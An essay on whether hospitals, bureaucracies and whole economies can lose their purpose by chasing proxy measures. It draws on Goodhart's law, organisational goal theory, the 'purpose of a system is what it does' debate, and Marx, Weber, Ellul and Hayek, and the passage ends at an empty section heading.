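# Can large social systems lose their purpose? Proxy targets and growth without an aim

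## What would it mean for a large social system to lose its goal?

Modern economies, government bureaucracies and online platforms are managed largely by numbers. Company directors are judged on profit, head teachers on test scores, health ministers on waiting times, and the engineers of a video platform on the minutes that viewers spend on it. Each number stands in for something that people want but find hard to measure, such as useful goods or educated children, and the number can improve when the thing itself does not. Social scientists have written about this since at least 1940, when the sociologist Robert Merton described officials who had come to treat the rules of their office as its purpose. Economists took up the problem in the 1970s, and AI researchers have since formalised parts of it mathematically. This work has led to a larger worry that a whole system of organisations could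 keep growing, by its own measures, after it has stopped serving any end that people endorse.

To judge that worry, we need to know what "goal" means for something that is not a person. The example of a hospital helps distinguish the different meanings.

### A hospital and its waiting list

Suppose a town builds a public hospital whose charter promises to treat the sick of the district, the most urgent cases first. That promise is the hospital's *stated goal*, the purpose that an organisation or its founders announce. The health ministry cannot see how much healthier the hospital makes the district, so it tracks the share of patients treated within eighteen weeks and dismisses managers whose share is too low. That share is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure.

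An organisation's *operative goal* is the one it actually pursues, as shown by its decisions, budget and staff rota. It may have little to do with the charter. If a hospital's managers hire a surgeon for the most serious cases, the operative goal matches the stated one. But they might spend the same money on quick minor operations because removing a mole on time counts as much as replacing a heart valve on time. The operative goal has then moved towards raising the share of patients treated within eighteen weeks, possibly without anyone at the hospital having decided to change it.

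Neither goal is necessarily worth having. A *human-endorsed end* is an outcome that the people affected would still want after learning what it involves and thinking it over. Most patients want a short wait, but some would reconsider if they learned that the hospital shortens waits by cancelling follow-up appointments. The idea assumes that what people choose can differ from what they would want on reflection, and some economists reject that assumption. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), a survey of failed measures from neuroscience to ecology, cites Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who argued in 1988 that an addict's drug-taking reflects the addict's preferences by definition. If Becker and Murphy are right, a system that supplies whatever people choose cannot be giving them something they would reject on reflection. John and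 colleagues leave open what a person's real good consists in, and ask only that nobody automatically equate it with what the person does.

A ministry can rely on a proxy without losing its purpose. John and colleagues give three reasons why proxies are nearly unavoidable. First, the goal often can't be observed directly, as with the health of a district. Second, nobody can foresee every consequence of a treatment or a policy. Third, choosing consistently between options requires ranking them on a single scale. The same reasons apply at lower levels. The ministry uses one proxy to steer the hospital, and the hospital's managers use others to steer their departments.

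### How a system comes to push a number up

An *optimising system* is any arrangement that reliably increases some quantity, through deliberate choice, incentives or selection, whether or not anyone intends the result. The essay *The ground of optimization* uses a similar definition, drawn from physics and computer science, which covers any system that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A crew building a house qualifies because if someone knocks out a few walls overnight, the crew puts them back the next day. Billiard balls in motion do not, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest. The system doesn't need a mind, so a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies.

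Social systems fit this definition loosely. Unlike the essay's systems, they are not sealed off from their surroundings, and a growing economy has no end state to settle into. But the test still applies. If the hospital's eighteen-week share recovers after a strike, after a flu outbreak and after a change of managers, then something in the arrangement is pushing it up.

That something may be a planner, such as a minister who wants shorter waits and orders a second operating theatre. It may also be a set of incentives. If the ministry pays a bonus for each patient treated in time, surgeons, clerks and ward managers each do what earns the bonus, even if none of them cares about the total number of patients treated in time.

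*Selection* requires even less. Variants that survive and spread become common, regardless of what anyone wants. For example, some hospitals might happen to book appointments in a way that produces short recorded waits. The ministry expands those hospitals, closes others, and sends trainee managers to learn from the ones that grew. After twenty years the booking practice is everywhere, even if no one adopted it to improve the figure. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) describes a simulation of this kind by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, in which research groups compete on how much they publish. No scientist in the model changes methods in response to incentives, but careless methods spread because groups that use them publish more and train more successors. The result assumes that there is always a way to publish more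 by being less careful, but it shows that a field can drift from its purpose without anyone cheating or changing their aims.

The origin of a system's target affects how hard the system is to redirect. *The ground of optimization* compares systems by how small a change would point them at a new target. A robot may need only a few changed entries in memory, while a tree would need new genes in every cell. A planned hospital is similar to the robot, since persuading the minister may be enough. If the target comes from a bonus scheme, the scheme has to be rewritten, and the people paid under it may resist. If it comes from selection, no office holds the target, and a reformer has to change the conditions under which hospitals grow or close.

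### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once rewards or selection depend on it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984, a reprint of the 1975 paper) calls Britain's experience with the approach to monetary management it adopted in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries were trying to control inflation through the money supply. Each picked the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked.

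Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." A later first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Others turned the line into a law and widened its scope. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name wherever people push a metric so far that pushing further is useless or harmful.

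The version most people know is about universities. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, drawing on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was writing about the spread of audit through British higher education, where inspectors examined a university's arrangements for teaching more than the teaching itself. Strathern argued that this kind of audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, reports that academics still fit their research topics to what they think journals expect, some simply to survive in their jobs, and that managers work on teaching indicators and student satisfaction scores.

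The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a stronger claim two decades before Strathern. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) is about how to tell whether government programmes work. Campbell argued that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He thought school tests, for example, could be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but saw a danger in making the scores the goal of teaching.

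Writers often treat the three sentences as interchangeable, yet they predict different things for the hospital. On Goodhart's wording, the old link between short waits and good care weakens once the ministry acts on it. On Strathern's, the ministry can no longer tell from the figures which hospitals are good. Both could happen while patients fare no worse than before. Campbell's sentence is about the care itself. A later scholarly essay, *Campbell’s Law*, stresses this, and adds that the cause need not be petty cheating: in some settings people lose the habits that used to keep their work honest. Campbell's sentence therefore comes closest to *proxy failure*, the case in which pushing the proxy up makes the underlying goal worse off. (John and colleagues use that phrase more broadly, for any divergence between the two.)

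### Three routes to a lost purpose

**The proxy replaces the goal.** Clerks at the hospital learn to restart a patient's clock by sending the patient back to the family doctor for a fresh assessment. Surgeons take the easy cases first. The eighteen-week share rises, but the district is no healthier. Someone, often an outsider, has to measure health separately to detect this. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) cites a health-risk algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need, and so gave sicker Black patients too low a priority. The error stayed largely invisible until Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited the algorithm in 2019.

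A gap between a measure and its goal is only weak evidence that the goal has been lost. John and colleagues note that the divergence is often partial, and that a proxy can inflate while remaining informative. The formal analysis in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is less reassuring, describing conditions under which tiny gains in a proxy cause arbitrarily large losses in whatever it leaves out. Whether a goal is lost or just badly measured depends on how people respond when they learn of the gap. If ministers and managers learn that the waiting figures no longer reflect care, and could act on this, but still base hiring, pay and building on those figures, the proxy has become the operative goal.

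Braganza uses the term *lock-in* for a system that stays stable despite widely acknowledged problems, and gives as examples standardised tests and the journal impact factor, a score based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Both have survived years of complaint from the people who use them, which suggests lock-in but may also mean that nobody has found a better measure. According to the first-person account of Goodhart's law, inertia also arises because authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, and may overlook manipulation to claim success.

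**Survival replaces the goal.** Merton's term *goal displacement* covers the replacement of an organisation's purpose by its rules, its measures or its own survival. Survival is the hardest of these to diagnose, because a closed hospital treats no one, so every manager has good reason to protect the budget. Diagnosis requires a case in which survival and purpose call for different actions. Suppose that a new drug makes most of the hospital's operations unnecessary. Managers who hold to the charter shrink the surgical wing. Managers who keep the wing full by operating on people who would do as well on the drug are putting the hospital's survival ahead of its purpose. A third group might turn the wing over to care of the elderly, which the town also wants. This also keeps the building open and drops part of the stated goal, but the hospital still serves an end that people endorse.

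**The people drop out while the process continues.** A hospital with no patients has no waiting list, and it could meet every target if its income depended only on records and invoices that its software exchanged with an insurer's software. Real hospitals need patients, nurses and taxpayers, which gives managers a reason to heed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or customers. This *implicit alignment* adds to the open influence people have through voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to weaken if AI comes to do the work, and output could then rise while less and less of it served what anyone wanted. The extreme case is a *closed production loop*, in which producers' output goes only into making more producers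 and none of it goes to people.

A strong sign that an economy had lost its goal would be growth that continued undisturbed while the share of output that people consume or control shrank towards nothing. A fall in labour's share of GDP would not prove much alone, since people could live on dividends or state payments, as Kulveit and colleagues accept. They put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of American GDP and labour's share at about 60 per cent, which has barely changed in over a century. By those figures, the present American economy is nowhere near a closed loop. No one has observed a whole economy growing without people in this way. The argument is a forecast, and its central mechanism is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues remark of implicit alignment, "we have never seen its absence".

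### Pursuing a goal badly, and never having had one

In 1902 the French colonial officials of Hanoi, afraid of plague, offered a bounty for dead rats and later for rats' tails. According to John and colleagues, tailless rats then appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed, and some residents farmed rats for the money. When the officials ended the scheme, they released the now-worthless rats, and the city had more rats than before. This was a clear case of proxy failure, but an organisation can do great harm to its goal without losing it. The officials still wanted fewer rats, and they stopped paying when they saw what the payments did.

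The opposite mistake is to assume that a system has lost a purpose it never had. *Building less-flawed metrics* lists, among the causes of bad measurement, confusion about the goal and, worse, an incoherent goal. The town's councillors may have built the hospital for the construction jobs and written the charter afterwards. Braganza concedes that the "societal goal" of a competitive system may be a mere public justification. To say that a hospital has *lost* its goal, then, one needs evidence that the goal once governed decisions, preferably even when following it made managers look bad. An example would be a year in which managers treated the urgent cases first and took the blame for the figures.

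Such evidence is much harder to find for a market or a national economy. A sceptic can read the hospital's charter and old budgets, but nobody founded a national economy, and it has no charter. Braganza takes the purpose of markets to be the well-being of those who take part, and argues that one has to posit a goal before one can say that a measure has drifted away from it. That is true, but positing a goal is easy and doesn't show that the system has one. John and colleagues ascribe goals to peahens choosing a mate because it is a convenient way to describe their behaviour, without supposing that the birds have those goals in mind.

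## Can an organisation have a goal at all?

An organisation can lose a goal only if it had one, and organisation theorists disagree about whether organisations have goals. *Organizational goals* (Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues, 2018), a review of research on firms, calls the existence of definite goals a central premise of its field. It defines such a goal as a desired outcome that can guide what an organisation does and help people judge how well it performs. The definition leaves open who has to desire the outcome: the founders, the current managers, all the employees, or the organisation itself.

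### Constraints and bargains

The American social scientist Herbert Simon thought the trouble began with a mistaken view of how managers make decisions. In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), he argued that they look for an action that meets a list of requirements, and rarely for the one that does most for a single aim. Someone choosing a diet, for example, might look for the cheapest one that supplies enough calories and vitamins. We usually call low cost the goal and the nutrients constraints, but the same person could fix the budget and look for the most nourishing diet. Simon concluded that which requirement we call the goal is largely a matter of convenience.

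On this account, an organisation's goals are requirements that come with people's jobs. A hospital pharmacist may work for the salary but still reorders a drug before it runs out, because that is part of the job. In the town hospital, "most urgent cases first" would be one requirement alongside the budget, the fire regulations and the eighteen-week target. The hospital loses that requirement when its managers begin to approve plans that violate it.

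But a hospital also follows its fire regulations, and nobody thinks it exists to do so. Simon partly resolved this difficulty by distinguishing requirements that prompt people to look for new courses of action from those that only rule out courses already proposed. We tend to keep the word "goal" for the first kind. The charter's promise is working as a goal if managers still look for ways to treat urgent cases sooner, but it has become more like a fire regulation if they only check that a plan doesn't openly break it.

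Understanding Society's *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) finds Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* surprisingly positive about how rationally organisations gather information and make decisions. Richard Cyert and James March gave more weight to conflict in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Gibbons's *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (2019) quotes their claim that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not."

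For Cyert and March, a firm is a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. Executives can't get them to agree on one overriding aim just by paying them. They win support largely with promises about policy, and those promises become the firm's goals. Gibbons gives the example of a business-school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. The promise rewards the strategy professors and also changes what the school does.

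Bargains of this kind can contradict one another for years, because different departments attend to different goals at different times. The evidence that firms work partly in this way is good. *Structuring the situation* (2023) counts well over 200 studies of what firms do when a result falls below the level their managers consider acceptable. Managers judge that level from the firm's own past and from its rivals. Firms with disappointing profits raise research spending, launch products or change strategy. Firms that lose market share change their position in the market, and those that have accidents become safer. A firm can therefore have several goals and act on each when the relevant result falls short. But most of the studies concern profitability, which investors watch closely anyway. Kotlar and colleagues point out that researchers know much less about how the bargaining produces goals.

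If Cyert and March are right, "the hospital has lost its goal" usually means that a bargain has lapsed. Perhaps the surgeons and nurses agreed ten years ago to put urgent cases first, and a newer alliance of accountants and ministry officials prefers other terms. Patients may suffer from the change, but the hospital never had a goal beyond that bargain.

### Reading goals from policies

The sociologist Charles Perrow suggested finding out which deal is in force by looking at an organisation's operating policies. His paper *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961) calls the goals found there "operative" and the stated goals "official". OpenStax's *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements*, a chapter of a management textbook, describes official goals as usually ambiguous because they are meant to win acceptance from the groups an organisation depends on. For example, a university's aim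 of becoming "the school of first choice" rules out very little.

Perrow also tried to predict operative goals. Every organisation has to raise capital, gain acceptance, assemble skills and coordinate work. Whichever group handles the most pressing of these tasks tends to gain power, and its interests then shape policy. In non-profit hospitals, trustees had the most influence where money and public acceptance were scarce, doctors where medical skill mattered most, and administrators where the work had become hard to coordinate. Perrow's hospitals illustrate this scheme more than they test it. Still, someone who believes the town hospital has dropped its founding purpose can use the scheme by checking which group now controls the budget and what it has cut.

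### Acting first and finding reasons later

Perrow assumed that some group's goals win, but Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, described organisations in which it is hard to say that anyone's goals win. They drew on studies of universities, which they called organised anarchies. Members have vague and inconsistent preferences, don't understand how the organisation works, and drift in and out of decisions. Such an organisation "discovers preferences through action more than it acts on the basis of preferences". A committee meeting resembles a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and favourite solutions they have at the time. Someone keen on computers, for instance, looks for a problem that a computer would solve.

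Cohen and colleagues turned this into a simulation with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty time periods. In each period, every decision maker works on whichever available choice is nearest to completion, and every problem attaches to a choice by much the same rule. The organisation makes a choice once the effort spent on it covers what its attached problems require. The decision makers can supply 66 units of useful effort in total, and the twenty problems require 22 units in the easiest version and all 66 in the hardest. Nothing in the model represents a common goal, yet the organisation still makes choices, though often only after the problems have moved to another choice or before any have arrived.

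The simulation shows that an organisation could keep making decisions without shared aims. It can't show how many real organisations do, because Cohen and colleagues built the absence of shared aims into it. They expected the theory to describe some of what almost any organisation does, but not all of it. Where the theory applies, saying that an organisation has lost its goal can be misleading. Suppose a university builds a laboratory because a donor offers one, and its senate explains afterwards that the aim was research. A critic who accuses the university of abandoning research is holding it to an explanation that played no part in the decision.

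### Three trustees and three votes

Cyert and March argued that a group has no goal of its own because its members are in conflict. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argued that some groups are agents with aims of their own, even when their members disagree. Their case rests largely on a puzzle called the *discursive dilemma*.

Suppose three trustees run the town hospital, and a new drug might replace most of its surgery. They all agree to shrink the surgical wing if, and only if, the drug works as well as surgery and the hospital can afford it for everyone who needs it. Then they vote on three questions.

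| | Does the drug work as well? | Can the hospital afford it? | Should the wing shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trustee B | Yes | No | No |
| Trustee C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee's views are consistent, yet the board, voting by majority, accepts both conditions and then refuses to do what it has agreed would follow from them. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. When questions are connected in this way, no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can turn every combination of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent set of group views.

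To avoid contradicting itself, the board can vote only on the two conditions and let the answers settle the third question. It then shrinks the wing, although two of the three trustees would have voted against that. Alternatively, the trustees can take a trial vote, notice the contradiction and decide which answer to give up. Either way, the board's position on the wing may differ from that of most trustees. If a board keeps its positions consistent over the years and acts on them, List and Pettit count it as an agent whose beliefs and aims are not simply those of its members.

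The dilemma is about judgements, and a board could have consistent opinions about drugs and budgets without having any aim. Cyert and March could also reply that the trustees chose the procedure for reasons of their own and can abandon it. But disagreement alone does not prove that a group has no goal, because these trustees disagree on every question and their board can still reach a consistent position. Whether a particular hospital has a goal depends on whether its board has such a procedure and whether the board's decisions change what happens on the wards.

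### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer was a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. He proposed ignoring what boards believe and announce, and held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". In a speech that the blogger Nelhage quotes, Beer called this "bald fact" and a better starting point than "the familiar attributions of good intention". Taken literally, the dictum means that no system could lose its purpose, because a hospital that stopped healing people would just have acquired a different one.

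In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the dictum obviously false. A cancer hospital aims to cure as many patients as possible, but it cures only about two thirds of them because cancer is hard to cure. New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide as a side effect of moving people. The dictum would also imply that the purpose of a defeated army is to lose.

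Alexander answered many of the replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the last word abbreviates the dictum). One reader argued that the hospital is designed to cure 66 per cent of patients, given its money, doctors and approved drugs, since a hospital designed to cure 99 per cent would look wholly different. Alexander replied that a purpose ought to predict behaviour. He argued that a hospital offered a cheap and easy way to cure more patients will eventually adopt it, but its managers will fire anyone who suggests that a good doctor go back to drinking to lower the cure rate from 70 per cent to 66. This is close to the test for an optimising system, which is to see what people restore after a disturbance, because staff would work to reverse a fall in the cure rate but not a rise.

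Aashish Reddy defended a narrower version of the dictum. Reddy accepted that it works badly for cancer hospitals, where the difficulty of the task limits the results, but thought it suited organisations whose own incentives produce the bad outcome. For example, a civil service may say it exists to deliver rapid change but reward caution and slowness. Its leaders could get a different result by changing the rewards, so the slowness is some evidence of what the system is for. Alexander answered that "purpose" is a synonym for "goal", and that ordinary English can already describe this case by saying that the goal is rapid change and perverse incentives prevent it.

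Reddy, in the essay *Come On Scott Alexander*, distinguished goals, which are mental states and so belong to individuals, from purposes, which belong to systems. The purpose of a bird's wing is flight, although nobody designed the wing with that goal. Reddy also asked whose goals would count as the system's, given that founders, leaders and staff often want different things. Alexander ran into the same difficulty when considering another reader's suggestion to ask whether a system would drop its bad effects if it could keep the good ones. Alexander liked the test but imagined a charity whose board, donors and junior staff would gladly stop paying the chief executive if the poor got just as much help, while the chief executive would not. One way to settle such a case, suggested by Perrow's method, is to see whose wishes the budget follows.

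A reader quoted the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that we should deduce a system's purpose from its behaviour. Alexander agreed that this makes sense for an undesigned system with no humans in it, but refused to extend it to any collection of people whose actions together produce some result. In San Francisco, as Alexander describes it, some groups build shelters for homeless people while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Both do what they claim to do, and their conflict prolongs homelessness. Describing them as one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness makes the situation harder to understand.

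Nelhage thinks that people in this dispute often talk past each other, because some use the dictum as advice to study what a system really does and others use it to infer what its operators secretly want. The advice is sound, but an organisation's repeated failure at its stated goal is evidence of a different operative goal only to the extent that the people in charge knew about the failure and could have done better.

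### Losing a goal and ceasing to perform a function

A *function* is a useful effect that a system reliably has, whether or not anyone aims at it. The function of a wing, for example, is flight. A *goal* needs someone to hold it, so an organisation has one in the strict sense if some person or body has the authority to decide what the organisation is for, and has changed what the organisation does when results fell short.

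The town hospital meets this standard if its trustees once moved money from minor operations to the heart unit because urgent patients were waiting. A ministry under a determined minister or a company controlled by its founder can also meet it. The hospital loses its goal when the trustees stop making such corrections, even if they still meet every month and print the charter. A hospital that runs on shifting bargains is a weaker example of a lost goal, because a new majority may have replaced a deal that never bound anyone for long. A university of the kind Cohen and colleagues describe may have no overall goal to lose, even if its medical school has a clear one.

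Housing markets, national economies and arms races do not meet the standard, because nobody has the authority to settle what they are for. (Some economists hold that an economy needs no common goal.) A government can adopt cheap housing as a goal and later lose that goal, but a housing market can only stop performing a function, much as the wings of the ostrich's ancestors stopped lifting them off the ground. This may matter just as much to the people affected, since a family that can't find a home is equally badly off whether or not the market ever had a goal. But a critic who says that the market has lost this function has to show that it used to house families like this one and no longer does.

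## Is it a fault in an economy to have no common goal?

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, thought a great merit of a market economy was that nobody decides what it is for, because people with different aims can then help one another without first having to agree on them. Critics since the nineteenth century have feared that if nobody sets a purpose, making money or keeping the system running will become the purpose by default.

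### Buying in order to sell

Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, compared two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. Marx wrote this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The peasant sold the corn to get the clothes, so the process ends once the peasant has them to wear. A merchant starts and ends with money, buying 2,000 lb of cotton for £100 and reselling it for £110. Marx wrote this as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original money plus an increment that he called surplus-value.

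A peasant who sells corn to buy clothes gains something he can use even if the two are worth the same, but a merchant who starts with £100 gains only if he ends with more. Marx therefore thought the merchant's circuit had no natural stopping point. A peasant can have enough clothes, but £110 is still a limited sum, as £100 was, and any reason for turning £100 into more applies equally to £110. If the merchant spends the money on living well, it is no longer capital, and if he hoards it, it stops growing. Marx found the same contrast in Aristotle, who distinguished running a household, which needs only so many goods, from money-making, which has no limit. In *Capital Volume II*, Marx argued that a manufacturer's capital has the same purpose as the merchant's, whether one traces its circuit from money, production or finished goods.

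The argument is that nothing in the exchange itself sets a point at which the merchant should stop. Merchants may still stop for other reasons, as when someone with a fortune and a taste for gardening sells up at fifty. Marx's definition allows for this, since an owner of money acts as a capitalist only so far as getting more of it is the sole motive. The cotton still has to be useful, because the merchant gets £110 only from somebody who wants it, who may be a peasant with money from selling corn or a spinner who hopes to sell the yarn at a profit. Selling something useful is a requirement for the merchant rather than the goal, as meeting the fire regulations is for a hospital.

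### Why the merchant doesn't retire

Max Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905) describes a farm worker who mowed 2½ acres a day at one mark an acre. His employer raised the rate to 1¼ marks, hoping to speed up the harvest. The man could easily have mowed three acres and earned 3¾ marks, but he mowed two and earned the same 2½ marks as before. According to Weber, employers met this reaction surprisingly often. He concluded that people by nature want to live as they are used to living rather than to earn more and more.

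Weber contrasted the mower with Benjamin Franklin, who advised young tradesmen that time is money and that an idle half-day costs five shillings in lost earnings. Weber read this as a moral code that made it a duty to increase one's capital and avoid spontaneous enjoyment. Making money had become an end in itself, which Weber called irrational from the standpoint of a person's own happiness. He thought the code had religious roots, but that the economy of 1905 no longer depended on anyone believing in it. A manufacturer who defied the rules of the market for long enough would go out of business, and a worker who could not adapt would lose their job.

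This repairs a weakness in Marx's argument. A contented merchant may retire, but the trade passes to people who keep going, so accumulation doesn't depend on any one person's greed. Weber warned that this kind of selection can explain how a way of life persists but not where it came from, because the attitude had to be common in some group before the market could favour it. Even a complete account of why firms pursue profit would not establish how well they supply everyone else.

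### Exact accounts and unmet needs

Weber (1947) distinguishes formal from substantive rationality in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. *Formal rationality* is the extent to which people can, and do, calculate their economic decisions in numbers. Money allows the most exact calculation. *Substantive rationality* is the degree to which economic activity provides a given group of people with adequate goods, as judged by some ultimate values. Weber did not specify these values, which might be equality and social justice, but might also be the privileges of an aristocracy or a state's strength in war. Anyone who calls an economy substantively irrational therefore has to say whose values they are judging it by.

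Suppose the town sells its hospital to a company that keeps perfect accounts. The accounts show that cosmetic surgery on rich patients earns more per hour in the operating theatre than hernia repair on poor patients, so the company schedules its surgeons accordingly. The company's formal rationality is very high, but it is doing badly by the standard of the hospital's old charter, which put urgent cases first.

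Weber's explanation was that firms respond to *effective demand*, meaning wants that people have the money to pay for, so production depends on how wealth is distributed. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, in the introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, applied this to universities that depend on private gifts. He argued that donations are too subject to accident to measure how much a society values research.

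Weber held that formal and substantive rationality always conflict in principle, but he judged that they had coincided to a fairly high degree over the previous few decades, if the standard is a minimum subsistence for as many people as possible. He also thought that planners would calculate less exactly without market prices, and that a state that provided for workers' families whatever happened would weaken one of the main incentives to work. His distinction therefore doesn't condemn market economies in general, but it does mean that good accounts aren't evidence that needs are being met unless we also know who has the income.

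### Ends cut to fit the means

Marx and Weber worried about money, while the French thinker Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society*, worried about *technique*. P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* quotes his definition of technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", which covers advertising and police work as well as assembly lines. In Ellul's history of industry, each method created a need for another. Factories produced more goods than existing trade could absorb, so businesses had to organise distribution. Organised production needed disciplined labour, and tired workers needed mass entertainment. Coordinating all this took a stronger state, which needed propaganda because people would not give their full effort under compulsion alone. Ellul concluded that nobody could change one part of this system without changing the whole.

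One of Ellul's examples is the French oil port of Lavera. Tankers of more than 30,000 tons needed a deep channel and special docks, so the builders had to follow the international requirements of the oil trade. At ports without these facilities, small boats had to unload the tankers, which added about three dollars a ton to the cost of crude. Ellul called this necessity, but France could have paid the extra three dollars, so the channel was necessary only for people who wanted cheap oil.

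*From Essentialism to Constructivism*, an essay on the philosophy of technology, quotes Ellul's claim that technique "has become autonomous". The claim is weaker than it sounds. According to Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Ellul accepted that technique advances only by satisfying social needs, and that people want things and make decisions at every step. But he argued that some needs suit the available methods better than others, and that over time people learn to want what the methods can supply.

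Winner, an American political theorist, called this *reverse adaptation*, the adjustment of human ends to match the available means. The desire to talk to distant friends becomes a need for telephone service, and then a need to maintain and extend a national telephone network. Robert Merton had similarly remarked, in a passage that Mars Hill Audio quotes, that technique turns means into ends, so that know-how "takes on an ultimate value".

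Winner also described how large organisations bring about the change. After landing astronauts on the Moon, NASA proposed a space shuttle, voyages to the planets and colonies on asteroids. Winner thought the underlying argument each time was that the country should not let such a capable team fall apart. Power companies spent millions advertising appliances that use a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis. In examples Winner took from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, big manufacturers escaped market discipline by buying their suppliers or dictating terms to smaller firms.

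These cases are easier to check than Ellul's history. Winner did not think the pattern was universal or inherently wrong, and he accepted that people design every technology for some purpose at the outset. He suggested measuring how much of the American federal budget, or of the consumer's dollar, fitted the pattern, but did not attempt it. The cases therefore show that reverse adaptation happens, but not how much of an economy works that way.

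### How strangers serve one another

Hayek thought that complaints about an aimless economy arose because the word "economy" is misleading. A household, a farm or a firm is an economy in the strict sense, because someone divides known resources among ends ranked by importance. A country contains millions of such economies and has no single ranking of ends. Hayek proposed calling the order that arises between them a *catallaxy*, from a Greek verb that meant "to exchange" and also "to change from enemy into friend". On his view, it is a mistake to ask where a catallaxy is going, just as it is a mistake to ask for the destination of a road network when only the drivers have destinations.

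Prices make this possible. A shoe manufacturer does not know that Jones needs shoes, only that traders will buy a certain number of pairs at a certain price because they expect thousands of people like Jones to buy them. If aluminium becomes cheaper relative to magnesium, a manufacturer who can use either metal will switch to aluminium and leave more magnesium for others, without knowing why the price changed. Marx saw profit as the aim of the whole circuit, but Hayek saw it as a signal that leads producers to serve people they will never meet.

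Hayek even denied that there are ultimately any economic ends, because people want money for the sake of something else. Weber's Franklin seems to be an exception, since for him earning was an end in itself. But a few people like him don't undermine Hayek's argument, which doesn't depend on people's motives. Even a miser who makes shoes has to make shoes that fit.

The case against a common goal is that people in a large society disagree about what matters most, so an economy that followed one ranking of ends would make everyone work for it, including those who reject it. The authorities would have to suppress dissent because it would threaten the order itself. In a catallaxy, the law only has to establish what belongs to whom and how people may transfer it. It can't guarantee anyone a particular price without forcing someone else to pay it. Hayek added that a society with a single set of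 aims would learn less, since much of the knowledge we use comes from people pursuing ends we don't share.

This argument is strong against a plan that ranks everything, but weaker against a few shared ends pursued alongside private ones. A town that taxes its residents to build a hospital compels them to pay, but it doesn't tell them what to live for, and Hayek exempted taxation from his limit on coercion. Weber also saw compulsion inside the market, where people without property have to accept the authority of those who own it or risk leaving themselves and their children without necessities. Hayek's rules would allow this, since the employer takes nothing that belongs to the worker. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the threat of hunger counts as coercion when no particular person is making it.

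### Who gets to send the signals

The shoe manufacturer responds to Jones because Jones can pay. Hayek acknowledged that the market does not ensure that more important needs are met before less important ones. The mix of goods that producers supply depends on the strength of different demands, which depends on how incomes are distributed. The market tends to be efficient at supplying whatever mix people with money ask for. If it were fully efficient, nobody could have more of anything unless somebody else had less.

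In an invented village, a hundred households each spend £200 a week, or £20,000 in total. Then machines take over the work of ninety households, which have nothing else to sell. Their income goes to the other ten, which now spend £2,000 a week each, so total spending is still £20,000. Prices still accurately reflect what buyers want, and producers respond as efficiently as before, but the village economy now serves the purposes of only ten households.

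Hayek's standard for judging such a change was that policy should improve the prospects of any person picked at random. In this village, that person will probably have no prospects. His usual answer to people who lose their customers was that the same process had raised their incomes in the past, and that thousands of similar changes elsewhere would benefit them in the long run. This is a reasonable answer to a weaver who can learn another trade and will meanwhile pay less for bread, but not to someone who has nothing left to sell.

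One could give the ninety households an income. Hayek objected to authorities diverting goods to groups they thought deserving, but in a later volume of the same work he accepted a minimum income, paid outside the market, for people who could not support themselves. His defence of an order without common ends needs something like this, because such an order works for people who have labour to sell, property or a guaranteed income, and the market guarantees none of these. On Kulveit and colleagues' figures, the American economy is still very different from this village, but a country could become more like it without anyone breaking Hayek's rules.

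### More than a conflict of ends

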